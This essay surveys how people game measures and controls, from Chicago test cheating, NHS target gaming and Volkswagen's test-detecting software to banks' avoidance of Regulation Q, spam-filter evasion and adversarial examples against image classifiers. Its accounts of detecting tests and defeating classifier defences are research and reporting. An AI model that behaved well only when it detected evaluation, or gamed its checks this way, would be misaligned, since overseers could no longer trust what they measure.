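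Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with their pupils' tests. They used third- to seventh-grade results from the Iowa Test, a multiple-choice exam, and combined two kinds of evidence. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year, followed by a small rise or a fall the next, when the pupils had a different teacher and the boost disappeared. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who missed easy questions but got the hardest ones right. Either could be innocent by itself, since a very good teacher also produces a sharp rise in scores.

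By one estimate, serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because the method mainly catches clumsy cheating. A teacher who changed a few scattered answers on each sheet would probably escape detection.

The timing of the cheating supports the view that people game rules when they calculate that they will gain from it. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in low-scoring classrooms, but not in average or better ones, where pupils were already safely above the line and teachers had nothing to gain by changing their answers.

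In 2002 the city retested more than a hundred classrooms under close supervision, which gave the researchers a chance to check their method. Scores fell steeply in classrooms where the method had flagged likely cheating. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains.

Changing an answer sheet is concealment rather than gaming, like the false plates in Bogotá, but it too began with consequences attached to a proxy. The model doesn't explain why so many teachers under the same pressure showed no sign of cheating. Some no doubt feared getting caught, and others presumably thought it wrong. Both can count as part of the cost of faking, but that cost then differs between teachers, and the controller can't see it.

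### English hospitals and the eight-minute ambulance

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published a rating of up to three stars for each organisation in the National Health Service. It based the rating on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this a regime of "targets and terror" and collected evidence on how hospitals and ambulance services responded.

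From 1996 ambulances had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts, the bodies that run the service, managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 the same target became a key part of the trusts' star ratings, so missing it now had consequences. By the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

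Some of the improvement came from altering the records. A government inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls should tail off gradually as response times get longer, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that somebody had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine. The exam example shows the same pile and gap. Trusts also logged anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening, which affected which calls the target covered.

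Hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the clock had not yet started, until staff were confident of meeting the target. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Another target required emergency patients to have a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

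In the worst case that Bevan and Hood described, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. This involved no false figures. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that was probably an underestimate.

At least some of the improvement was real. In March 2003 virtually no patient in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, according to the official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 per cent. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in emergency departments rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 per cent. So patients did notice an improvement,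 but a smaller one than hospitals reported. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) defended the targets and argued that care had really improved.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, only 7 to 33 per cent of organisations gamed the rules. They could not say what the overall share was, because nobody had audited the data systematically and much of the evidence had come to light by accident. They suspected that the government preferred not to look for gaming.

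One classification divides people under a target into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, as one London hospital did when it suspended its transplant programme after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news, but they don't manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the controller's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example given is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

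Bevan and Hood attributed most of the gaming they described to reactive gamers, who wanted patients to get better but also wanted to keep their jobs. They feared that targets would create more reactive gamers, because honest managers would see that honesty put them at a disadvantage and start gaming too. The exam candidate who is truly at 75 and won't fake is in the same position as those honest managers.

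The altered times came from just above eight minutes, where they were easiest to bring under the line, which suggests calculation. Anger doesn't explain this pattern, because a resentful clerk would have as much reason to falsify a time of 12 minutes. People who work under "terror" may well be angry, but we can't tell from these records what the managers felt.

### What happens to goodwill under control

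Resentment is easier to study in a laboratory, where an experimenter can keep the stakes fixed and change only who imposes the rule. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld did this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment with students in Zurich. Each principal started with nothing and was paired with an agent who started with 120 units of money. The agent decided how much to give up, and the principal received double that amount. If the agent gave 20, for example, the agent kept 100 and the principal got 40.

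The principal could impose a minimum transfer before the agent chose, or leave the agent free to give any amount, including nothing. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20, depending on the treatment. Agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum before learning what their principal had decided.

On average, agents gave quite different amounts than they would have if they cared only about money. In that case, they would give nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so control would always benefit the person imposing it.

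| Minimum available | Average transfer when left free | Average transfer when controlled | Principals who chose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 19.9 | 25.4 | 48% |

Principals who could require a minimum transfer of 10 could expect 46 units if they left the agent free and only 35 if they imposed the minimum. The minimum raised the transfers of selfish agents, but many of the more generous ones responded by giving less, and with a low minimum this second effect was larger. Principals gained from control only when the minimum was 20, which forced much more out of the agents who would otherwise have given little.

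Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10. Agents gave more under this minimum than under the same one chosen by a principal, so they objected more to the other person's decision to restrict them than to the restriction itself. Many of those who reacted badly said they took that decision as a sign of distrust.

Other researchers have had trouble getting effects as large. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the treatment with a minimum of 10 and called the result "an unsuccessful replication study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when a principal controls them, but this usually offset little of what the principal gained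 from control.

They also asked people how motivated they would feel at work in imaginary situations, and the respondents were, unexpectedly, as hostile to control as those in the original study. To find out why, they ran the game with 228 more people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem readier to punish a controlling principal when no real money depends on it, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask employees how they would react to closer supervision.

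The relationship between the two sides matters too. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider reported in 2012 that a minimum often did not reduce effort when both parties had agreed to it. That fits Waller's point about people who never agreed to the rules they live under.

### The day-care fines

The best-known case of a control that backfired comes from Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was worth about $2.70, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

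In the six centres, the average number of late pickups per week was 8 before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average went from 10 to about 9 and then 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said they could not decide between them from their data, although people often cite the result as proof that penalties destroy goodwill. One is that parents were simply calculating the risk. The contract did not mention lateness, and parents didn't know how the manager might react if they were late too often. She might even expel the child. They learned from the fine that she was lenient and that the worst they faced was paying 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was cancelled.

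The other explanation is a change in social norms. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as a generous person whom they shouldn't exploit. Once lateness had a price, they felt entitled to buy as much of it as they liked. To explain why parents kept arriving late when the price went back to zero, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

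In the first account, parents learned that being late cost little, and in the second, they stopped feeling guilty about it. Neither account involves resentment. The parents weren't gaming the fine either, since they came late openly and paid it.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted Gneezy and Rustichini's data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study with managers who had agreed to take his calls, and published *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness again rose in the centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late already. This answers part of Rubinstein's complaint, although the same two researchers ran both studies, in the same kind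 of centre and with the same small fine.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, got the opposite result when they described the situation to people online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and the researchers didn't see the shift in moral attitudes that the norm explanation requires. But these people had no real child to collect or manager to deal with, so they couldn't learn from the fine that a real manager was lenient. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the calculation explanation than against the norm explanation.

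Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They noted that many American day-care centres charge steep fees that rise with the length of the delay, and that these centres seem to have few late parents.

### Which cause the evidence supports

Calculation is the much better supported cause of gaming. In Chicago and in the English health service, people tampered with the measure or worked around it when the stakes rose, and they did so near the threshold where doing so would benefit them. This evidence comes from real jobs with real consequences. It also shows that many people in the same position did neither, so a controller who assumes that everyone calculates will misjudge them, and may treat honest people unfairly by correcting for tricks they never used.

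In experiments on resentment, some people gave less to a person who had chosen to restrict them, particularly if the restriction demanded so little that it mainly conveyed distrust. The loss was usually modest when money was at stake. The participants had no measure to fake and no loophole to find, so the results are evidence about goodwill and only indirect evidence about gaming. An employee who resents a rule may plausibly search harder for a way around it, or be quicker to tell colleagues about one, but none of these experiments tested that.

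Resentment probably matters most in work that a controller can't measure well. A minimum transfer of 10 guarantees 10, and a hospital can require a nurse to complete a form, but neither requirement can compel the extra effort that people make because they want to. A controller who loses that effort may not see the loss in the figures, and may still believe that the control has worked.

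## Regulation and avoidance

American banks and their competitors spent several decades getting around a limit on the interest that banks could pay depositors. The economist Edward Kane based a general account of regulation on what they did.

Kane called this cycle of regulation and avoidance the regulatory dialectic, after the philosopher Hegel's pattern in which an idea provokes its opposite and the two then combine into a third. A regulation stops a firm from doing something profitable. The firm responds with avoidance, often by developing a substitute that does much the same for customers but falls outside the rule. Regulators then extend or rewrite the rule to cover the substitute, which gives firms something new to avoid. *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds* (Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues, 2024) quotes Kane's 1977 description of this as "a series of lagged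 responses", in which each side pursues its own aims given how it thinks the other will behave.

Avoidance in this sense is a kind of gaming. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, distinguished it from evasion, which breaks the rule. Unlike Dennett's bluffers, avoiders often don't have to hide what they are doing. The companies that got around the limit on deposit interest, for example, advertised widely.

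Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster, on average, than officials at the several competing agencies that supervise them. When technology and markets change quickly, banks respond before regulators do, and innovation can overwhelm the rules. A late response may also be weaker, because authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation once it is in wide use, as Kane argued in 2013. Regulators in a democracy also mostly can't punish firms for getting around a rule as if they had broken it, because firms can appeal to the courts.

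### The ceiling on deposit interest

In 1933, after thousands of bank failures, Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which are accounts that customers can withdraw from at any time. It also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cap the rates on savings accounts, which the Federal Reserve did in Regulation Q. Many people thought banks had competed for deposits by offering high interest, then made risky investments to pay for it.

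The cap on savings rates made little difference for about thirty years. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), banks could pay up to 2½ per cent in 1936, when Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) generally paid less than ¼ per cent. In 1955 the cap was still 2½ per cent, and the bills paid 1¾ per cent. By 1966 they paid nearly 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve kept raising the cap, but market rates often exceeded it, which gave savers a reason to move their money.

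Banks first tried to get around the interest caps by giving depositors toasters and umbrellas, providing cheque-writing below cost, and making it easier to shift money between savings and demand accounts. In 1966 Congress extended the caps to savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for housing, and let them pay slightly more than banks so that money would keep flowing into mortgages. Savers could still buy Treasury bills themselves, but in 1970 the Treasury raised the minimum purchase from $1,000 to $10,000, more than most of them could afford.

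Money market funds, which first appeared in the early 1970s, solved that problem for small savers. A fund pools its customers' money, buys Treasury bills, large bank certificates and short-term company debt, and pays out what these earn, less a fee. Most funds kept each share at exactly $1 and many let customers write cheques, so a share felt much like a bank deposit. But the customers were legally shareholders, and Regulation Q didn't apply to them. In 1981 a bank could pay 5.25 per cent on an ordinary savings account, while Treasury bills averaged about 14 per cent, a difference of more than $400 a year on $5,000.

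The funds held $3.9 billion at the end of 1977, $45.2 billion two years later and $182 billion at the end of 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In 1976, when the funds were still tiny, regulators had considered limiting them but decided not to. Henderson argues in *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* that this decision constrained policymakers later, which fits Kane's point about delay.

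*Money Market Mutual Funds* (Federal Reserve History, 2025) recounts the attempts that followed to restrain the funds, which were brief or unsuccessful. In 1979 the Justice Department declined to treat the funds' cheque-writing as illegal banking. In March 1980, as part of a programme against inflation, the Federal Reserve required funds to deposit with it, without interest, 15 per cent of any further growth in their assets, but it dropped the requirement in July. Its chairman, Volcker (1981), told Congress the following year that the funds had grown by more than $100 billion since the end of 1978, and he wanted them to hold reserves as banks did. The industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the funds, argued against this, and Congress did not act.

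Congress instead decided to lift the caps on the interest banks could pay. Large depositors could already get market rates, and politicians of both parties had come to see the caps as unfair to small savers. A 1980 law was meant to phase out the caps on savings accounts by 1986, and a 1982 law let banks offer a new account at market rates almost immediately. Customers began moving money back to banks, and the funds' assets fell from $223.2 billion in September 1982 to $210.9 billion in December. This effective response came about eleven years after the first fund. In a companion paper, Kane concluded that the caps had given savings and loan associations, which were mortgage lenders, only minor and temporary help.

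The ban on paying interest on demand deposits survived, though by then it affected only businesses. Banks got around it by sponsoring money market funds for their business customers. Jacewitz and colleagues studied prime institutional funds, which take money from companies and other large investors and buy private as well as government debt. Banks sponsored 0.7 per cent of this market in August 1987 and about half of it ten years later. In 2009 bank-sponsored funds held more than $600 billion.

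To find out whether the ban was the reason, Jacewitz and colleagues compared 44 banking groups that entered the business between 1988 and 1999 with 1,456 that did not. Groups that relied more on business deposits, and so had more to lose, were more likely to enter. A group whose business deposits were one percentage point higher as a share of its assets was 5 per cent more likely to enter. This is stronger evidence for Kane than the funds' overall growth, because it links avoidance to the banks that the rule hurt most. But it is only a correlation, and a bank with many business customers may have had other reasons to offer them a fund.

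In September 2008 one of the oldest money market funds lost money on debt issued by the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, and investors withdrew more than $400 billion from prime funds. Regulators later made banks hold more liquid assets against their commitments to the funds they sponsored, and in July 2011 they finally allowed interest on business demand deposits. By the end of 2016 bank-sponsored prime institutional funds held only $51 billion.

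Jacewitz and colleagues stretch the term when they call the banks' withdrawal, and their shift into funds that hold only government debt, a second round of circumvention. Regulators wanted less risk in the system, and a bank that closes a risky fund or replaces it with a safer one has mostly done what they hoped. If every response to a rule counts as avoidance, no evidence could count against Kane's theory.

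### Whether repeal settled the contest

Repeal ended the contest over Regulation Q because there was no longer a cap to avoid. The cycle converged only in the narrow sense that the controller gave up the control, as in the Hanoi rat hunt, although historians and Kane both doubt that the cap had been worth keeping.

In 1979 Cook and Duffield asked, in the subtitle of *Money Market Mutual Funds*, whether the funds were a reaction to regulation or a lasting innovation. They turned out to be both. The funds outlasted the rule they were created to get around, and by 2024 they held more than $6 trillion, according to the magazine *Financial History*. They have also led to new regulation. After 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission let funds charge fees or block withdrawals during a run. During the market panic of 2020, this made the runs worse, because investors hurried to withdraw their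 money before funds could block them, and in 2023 the commission largely abandoned the idea.

Jacewitz and colleagues suggested that the next substitute might be stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, typically $1. Issuers back them with bank deposits and government debt, which earn interest. In July 2025 Congress banned issuers from paying interest to holders, effective January 2027. Mondaq's *Why Does MiCA And The GENIUS Act Ban Stablecoin Interest* contrasts this with the European Union's ban, which also covers the firms that trade and hold the tokens. AP's *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards, say federal bank regulators* reported that US regulators decided in October 2026 to let exchanges keep passing the issuers' earnings to customers as rewards. The exchange Coinbase was offering up to 3.5 per cent, while the average savings account paid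 0.38 per cent.

The banks' position has reversed. No law now stops them from paying more, and they are asking for a tighter limit on what a competitor may pay.

In a 2013 paper, Kane described the regulatory dialectic as a game with "no stationary equilibrium". That is wrong for a contest over a single rule, which can end, as the one over Regulation Q did. It is more plausible for the wider contest over who may offer something like a bank deposit without being regulated as a bank, which has lasted for over fifty years.

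### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators used to test new cars' emissions indoors on rollers, so that every model faced the same conditions. They treated the laboratory result as a proxy for what the car would emit on the road. In the test they used from the 1990s, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, averaging 34 kilometres an hour. The pattern was public, so engineers knew what a car had to do to pass.

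Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre for new diesel cars. The cars met each new limit in the laboratory. But in 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesels built to a limit of 0.18 grams averaged 0.62 when tested on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that early diesels built to the 0.08 limit averaged about seven times that amount.

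Fuel consumption showed a similar gap. The council compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' own fuel records and found that real emissions were about 8 per cent higher than the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 40 per cent higher for those sold in 2015. Much of the gap came from legal gaming. Manufacturers could test cars in a warm laboratory with hard tyres and a full battery, and the rules allowed them many other small choices.

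In the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was stricter, the council paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's regulators tested them on rollers.

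Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the next year's models without a proper explanation, and Volkswagen confessed. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. Their software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time, and ran the pollution controls fully only during tests. At other times the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and the affair cost it more than €30 billion.

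This was concealment rather than gaming, since US law already banned such devices. Regulators knew of the trick because in 1998 makers of diesel lorry engines had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that let their engines pollute more on the motorway than in the test. Yet regulators still checked cars mainly in the laboratory, where the trick worked.

The European Commission had started work on a road test in 2011, and from September 2017 new models had to pass one. The car carries portable equipment for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and motorways. Manufacturers obtained a generous allowance, which at first let a diesel emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit (0.168 grams) and from 2020 let new models emit 1.43 times the limit (about 0.114 grams). The test did not cover all new cars until 2019, eight years after the Commission's researchers had published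 their road measurements.

The road test has worked fairly well for nitrogen oxides. Roadside sensors in European cities have measured much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the test than from earlier ones. Emissions can still be high in conditions outside the test's limits, such as very cold weather.

The gap between cars' official and actual fuel use shrank when Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, then began to widen again. In Germany, the council estimated the gap at about 8 per cent for cars from 2018 and 14 per cent for those from 2022. New cars in Europe now record their fuel use, and the Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol cars used 24 per cent more fuel than their official figures and diesels 18 per cent more. These results cover a different set of cars, so they don't continue the German series.

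The same data showed plug-in hybrids emitting about 3.5 times their official figure, because the official calculation assumed that people would drive on electricity much more than they did. Manufacturers benefited, since each hybrid lowered the fleet average used to set EU fines. Drivers who never plugged the car in probably weren't trying to game the rules. In 2025 the EU began applying a less generous assumption to new models.

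### A simulation of firms near the legal line

The fixed laboratory test made it easy to compare cars, but also to design them for the test. The same trade-off arises when governments publish rules as computer code so that firms can check whether they comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates what firms might do with such a rule.

Each simulated market has 80 firms, a regulator, and consumers who respond to price, quality, reputation and perceived risk. In each of 240 periods, every firm picks one of seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Strategies that come close to breaking the rule, or do break it, cost less and generally do more harm. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and they copy profitable competitors. The simulation was run 30 times under each of five regimes, and the results are averages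 over the last 30 per cent of every run. The harm score has no real-world unit.

| Regime | Harm to consumers | Borderline strategies | Loophole-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule that never changes | 0.175 | 83.0% | 14.5% |
| Clear rule that never changes | 0.202 | 86.8% | 11.4% |
| Clear rule, regulator adjusts the line and the audits | 0.194 | 84.3% | 12.2% |
| Clear rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.183 | 81.0% | 13.3% |
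| Clear rule with anti-gaming measures | 0.177 | 80.2% | 12.6% |

The anti-gaming regime adds some randomness to the audits and a check on outcomes, so signs of harm can trigger a review even if the firm complies with the rule. It stays within the regulator's existing audit budget. Compared with the clear, fixed rule, it reduced harm by about 12 per cent, but four-fifths of the firms' choices were still borderline. Loophole-shifting, in which a firm satisfies the coded condition while keeping a profitable risk, became slightly more common.

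Almost all of the improvement came from checking outcomes. When He removed that check, harm rose to 0.197, but removing the random element of the audits raised it only to 0.179. Adding audits without checking outcomes left harm at 0.196. The regulator that learned by trial and error also reduced harm, but it changed the rules far more than any other.

The vague rule led to about as much harm as the anti-gaming measures (0.175 against 0.177), so the measures only undid the extra harm that the clearer rule had caused. A clear rule may still be worth having because it helps honest firms avoid mistakes. The borderline category also seems to include many firms that are simply breaking the rule, since around half of the firms' choices under the clear, unchanging rule were open violations in versions with lighter and heavier penalties.

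He chose the costs and harms of each strategy rather than estimating them from a real industry, so the results can't be used to estimate how much real firms would game a rule. They show that firms which learn and copy one another are enough to produce crowding near the line, and that checking outcomes helps if the regulator can observe harm reasonably well. The simulated firms also choose from a fixed list of seven strategies, so the simulation can't test Kane's claim that firms will keep inventing new products, such as money market funds, faster than regulators can respond.

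### Rules that mostly held

Regulation Q and the Volkswagen affair are well known because they went wrong, and He built a market in which gaming is profitable. Like Dennett and Roy's examples, these cases can't show how often regulation provokes a gaming cycle, so Kane's theory may describe exceptions rather than the usual effect of regulation.

Companies mostly obeyed the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, even though they had a lot of money at stake. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and some related chemicals, and later agreed to phase them out. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996 and other countries by 2010. The world has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

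Some people did get around the ban. In the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, sometimes labelling new chemicals as recycled. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced around half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

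That episode suggests one reason the ban held. Governments relied on reported production, as regulators had once relied on the laboratory test for cars. But scientists could also measure the chemicals in air samples from a mountain in Hawaii, which a factory couldn't alter even if it falsified its records.

The small number of producers also helped. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so governments could watch factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners. The phase-out of leaded petrol in the United States shows the difference between policing users and policing producers. From the mid-1970s most new cars needed unleaded petrol, but leaded petrol was cheaper, and surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten drivers of these cars were using it. Some had widened the filler neck to fit the larger leaded nozzle. Drivers could no longer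 use leaded petrol once refineries stopped making it for cars.

The chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. Many switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Kane's avoiders move to less regulated substitutes in the same way, but here the switch counted as compliance because the new chemicals did not cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

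We can't tell from a single success which of these conditions mattered most, but the companies' good character probably doesn't explain it. A later climate agreement let chemical plants earn valuable credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that plants in Russia had produced more of the gas once they could earn credits for destroying it, much as people outside Hanoi had raised rats for their tails.

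## Attack and defence in computer security

Researchers can study gaming cycles more closely in computer security than in regulation, because they can often replay both sides' moves on the same data and count the results. The controller here is whoever runs the defence. Attackers mostly hide from the defence or break it, though a spammer who writes a message to score as harmless on a filter is gaming it. Some of these contests have gone on for decades, while in others the defender has stopped most attacks of a particular type.

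### Spam filters

Many early spam filters scored a message word by word. They learned from a collection of sorted mail how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate messages. If "winner" appears in 10 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail, finding it in a message makes the odds of spam ten times higher. A word like "agenda" might make them ten times lower. The filter multiplies these ratios and blocks the message if the result passes a threshold. Statisticians call the method naive Bayes because it treats the words as if they occurred independently.

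Spammers soon learned to get past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email and disguising words typical of spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer makes the cheapest set of changes that will beat the filter, or gives up if those changes would cost more than getting through is worth.

They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message or, in another version, replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

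| Filter | Spammer's response | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The improved filter works out which spam messages would look exactly like the one it received if a spammer had disguised them with as little effort as possible. If any of them is a likely original, the filter rates the message as more likely to be spam. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because an email that looks like spam is probably legitimate if a spammer would have disguised it.

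A real email provider could not expect to do so well, because the improved filter was given the penalty the spammer faced for each change, and the spammer was still planning against the old filter. The spammer also knew exactly how the old filter worked, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). But they also showed that an attacker can learn enough about some simple filters to get past them, so keeping a filter secret is only a partial defence.

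When Dalvi and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, it never reached an equilibrium. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, and the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail. Once spammers dropped the words, they looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but in every round it did much better than an ordinary filter would have.

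Email providers now judge a message by its sender and the sender's past behaviour as well as by its wording, which is easier to change. The security company Kaspersky estimated that nearly half of all email in 2024 was spam, while Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam. Spammers carry on because sending is cheap. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated a spam network found that almost 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases.

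### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. In a well-known example from 2014, a classifier labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence, after researchers added a faint pattern to it.

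To find a suitable change, an attacker usually works out the gradient, which describes how the classifier's answer responds to a small change in each pixel. Many defences made the standard attacks fail by scrambling the gradient or making it uninformative. But the pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who found them another way would succeed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They fully got around six and partly got around a seventh, and published their results before the conference. The two defences that held up involved training the classifier on adversarial examples, which made it more resistant but did not prove that it was safe.

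Nine defences from one conference aren't enough to estimate how often such defences fail in general. The review does show that a defender learns little by testing a defence only against existing attacks. A defence that had stopped every known attack could fail within weeks once skilled people designed an attack for it.

### What randomized smoothing can prove

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only within a threat model, which is a stated list of what the attacker can do. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for an attacker who can make any change up to a certain size to a picture.

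The method takes an ordinary classifier and runs it on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added to its pixels. The answer that comes up most often becomes the final answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the leading answer with probability *p*, which is more than a half. No change smaller than *R* can then alter the final answer, where

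*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share *p* of a bell curve to lie below it. If σ is 0.5, *R* is about 0.5 when the leading answer comes up 84 per cent of the time and about 1.5 when it comes up 99.9 per cent of the time.

The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most copies in the old cloud are about as likely to appear in the new one, so the leading answer can't lose its majority all at once. The formula gives the size of the smallest change that could remove that majority in the worst case.

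Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and provably stable against any change smaller than 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2022 another team, which included Carlini, raised this to 71 per cent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, which still left more than a quarter of the pictures without a correct and provably stable answer.

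A change of 0.5 is also very small. Researchers measure it by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to 0.5 could change one value by half its range, or every value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker over part of it usually produces a much larger change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to cover other kinds of change, along with negative results on the limits of smoothing.

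The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen's team used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk of error. The classifier's answer may also be stable but wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the same procedure from the attacker's side, to measure the size of the region around an altered picture in which the classifier would stay wrong.

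Within its threat model, though, the proof ends the cycle. An attacker can't beat it with a cleverer small change and has to make a larger change or one of a different kind.

### Memory-safe code on Android

Google has had more success in removing one type of flaw from Android, its operating system for phones. Programmers wrote much of Android in C and C++, languages that let a program mistakenly read or write outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to take over the device. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* page, these mistakes accounted for more than 60 per cent of Android's serious vulnerabilities.

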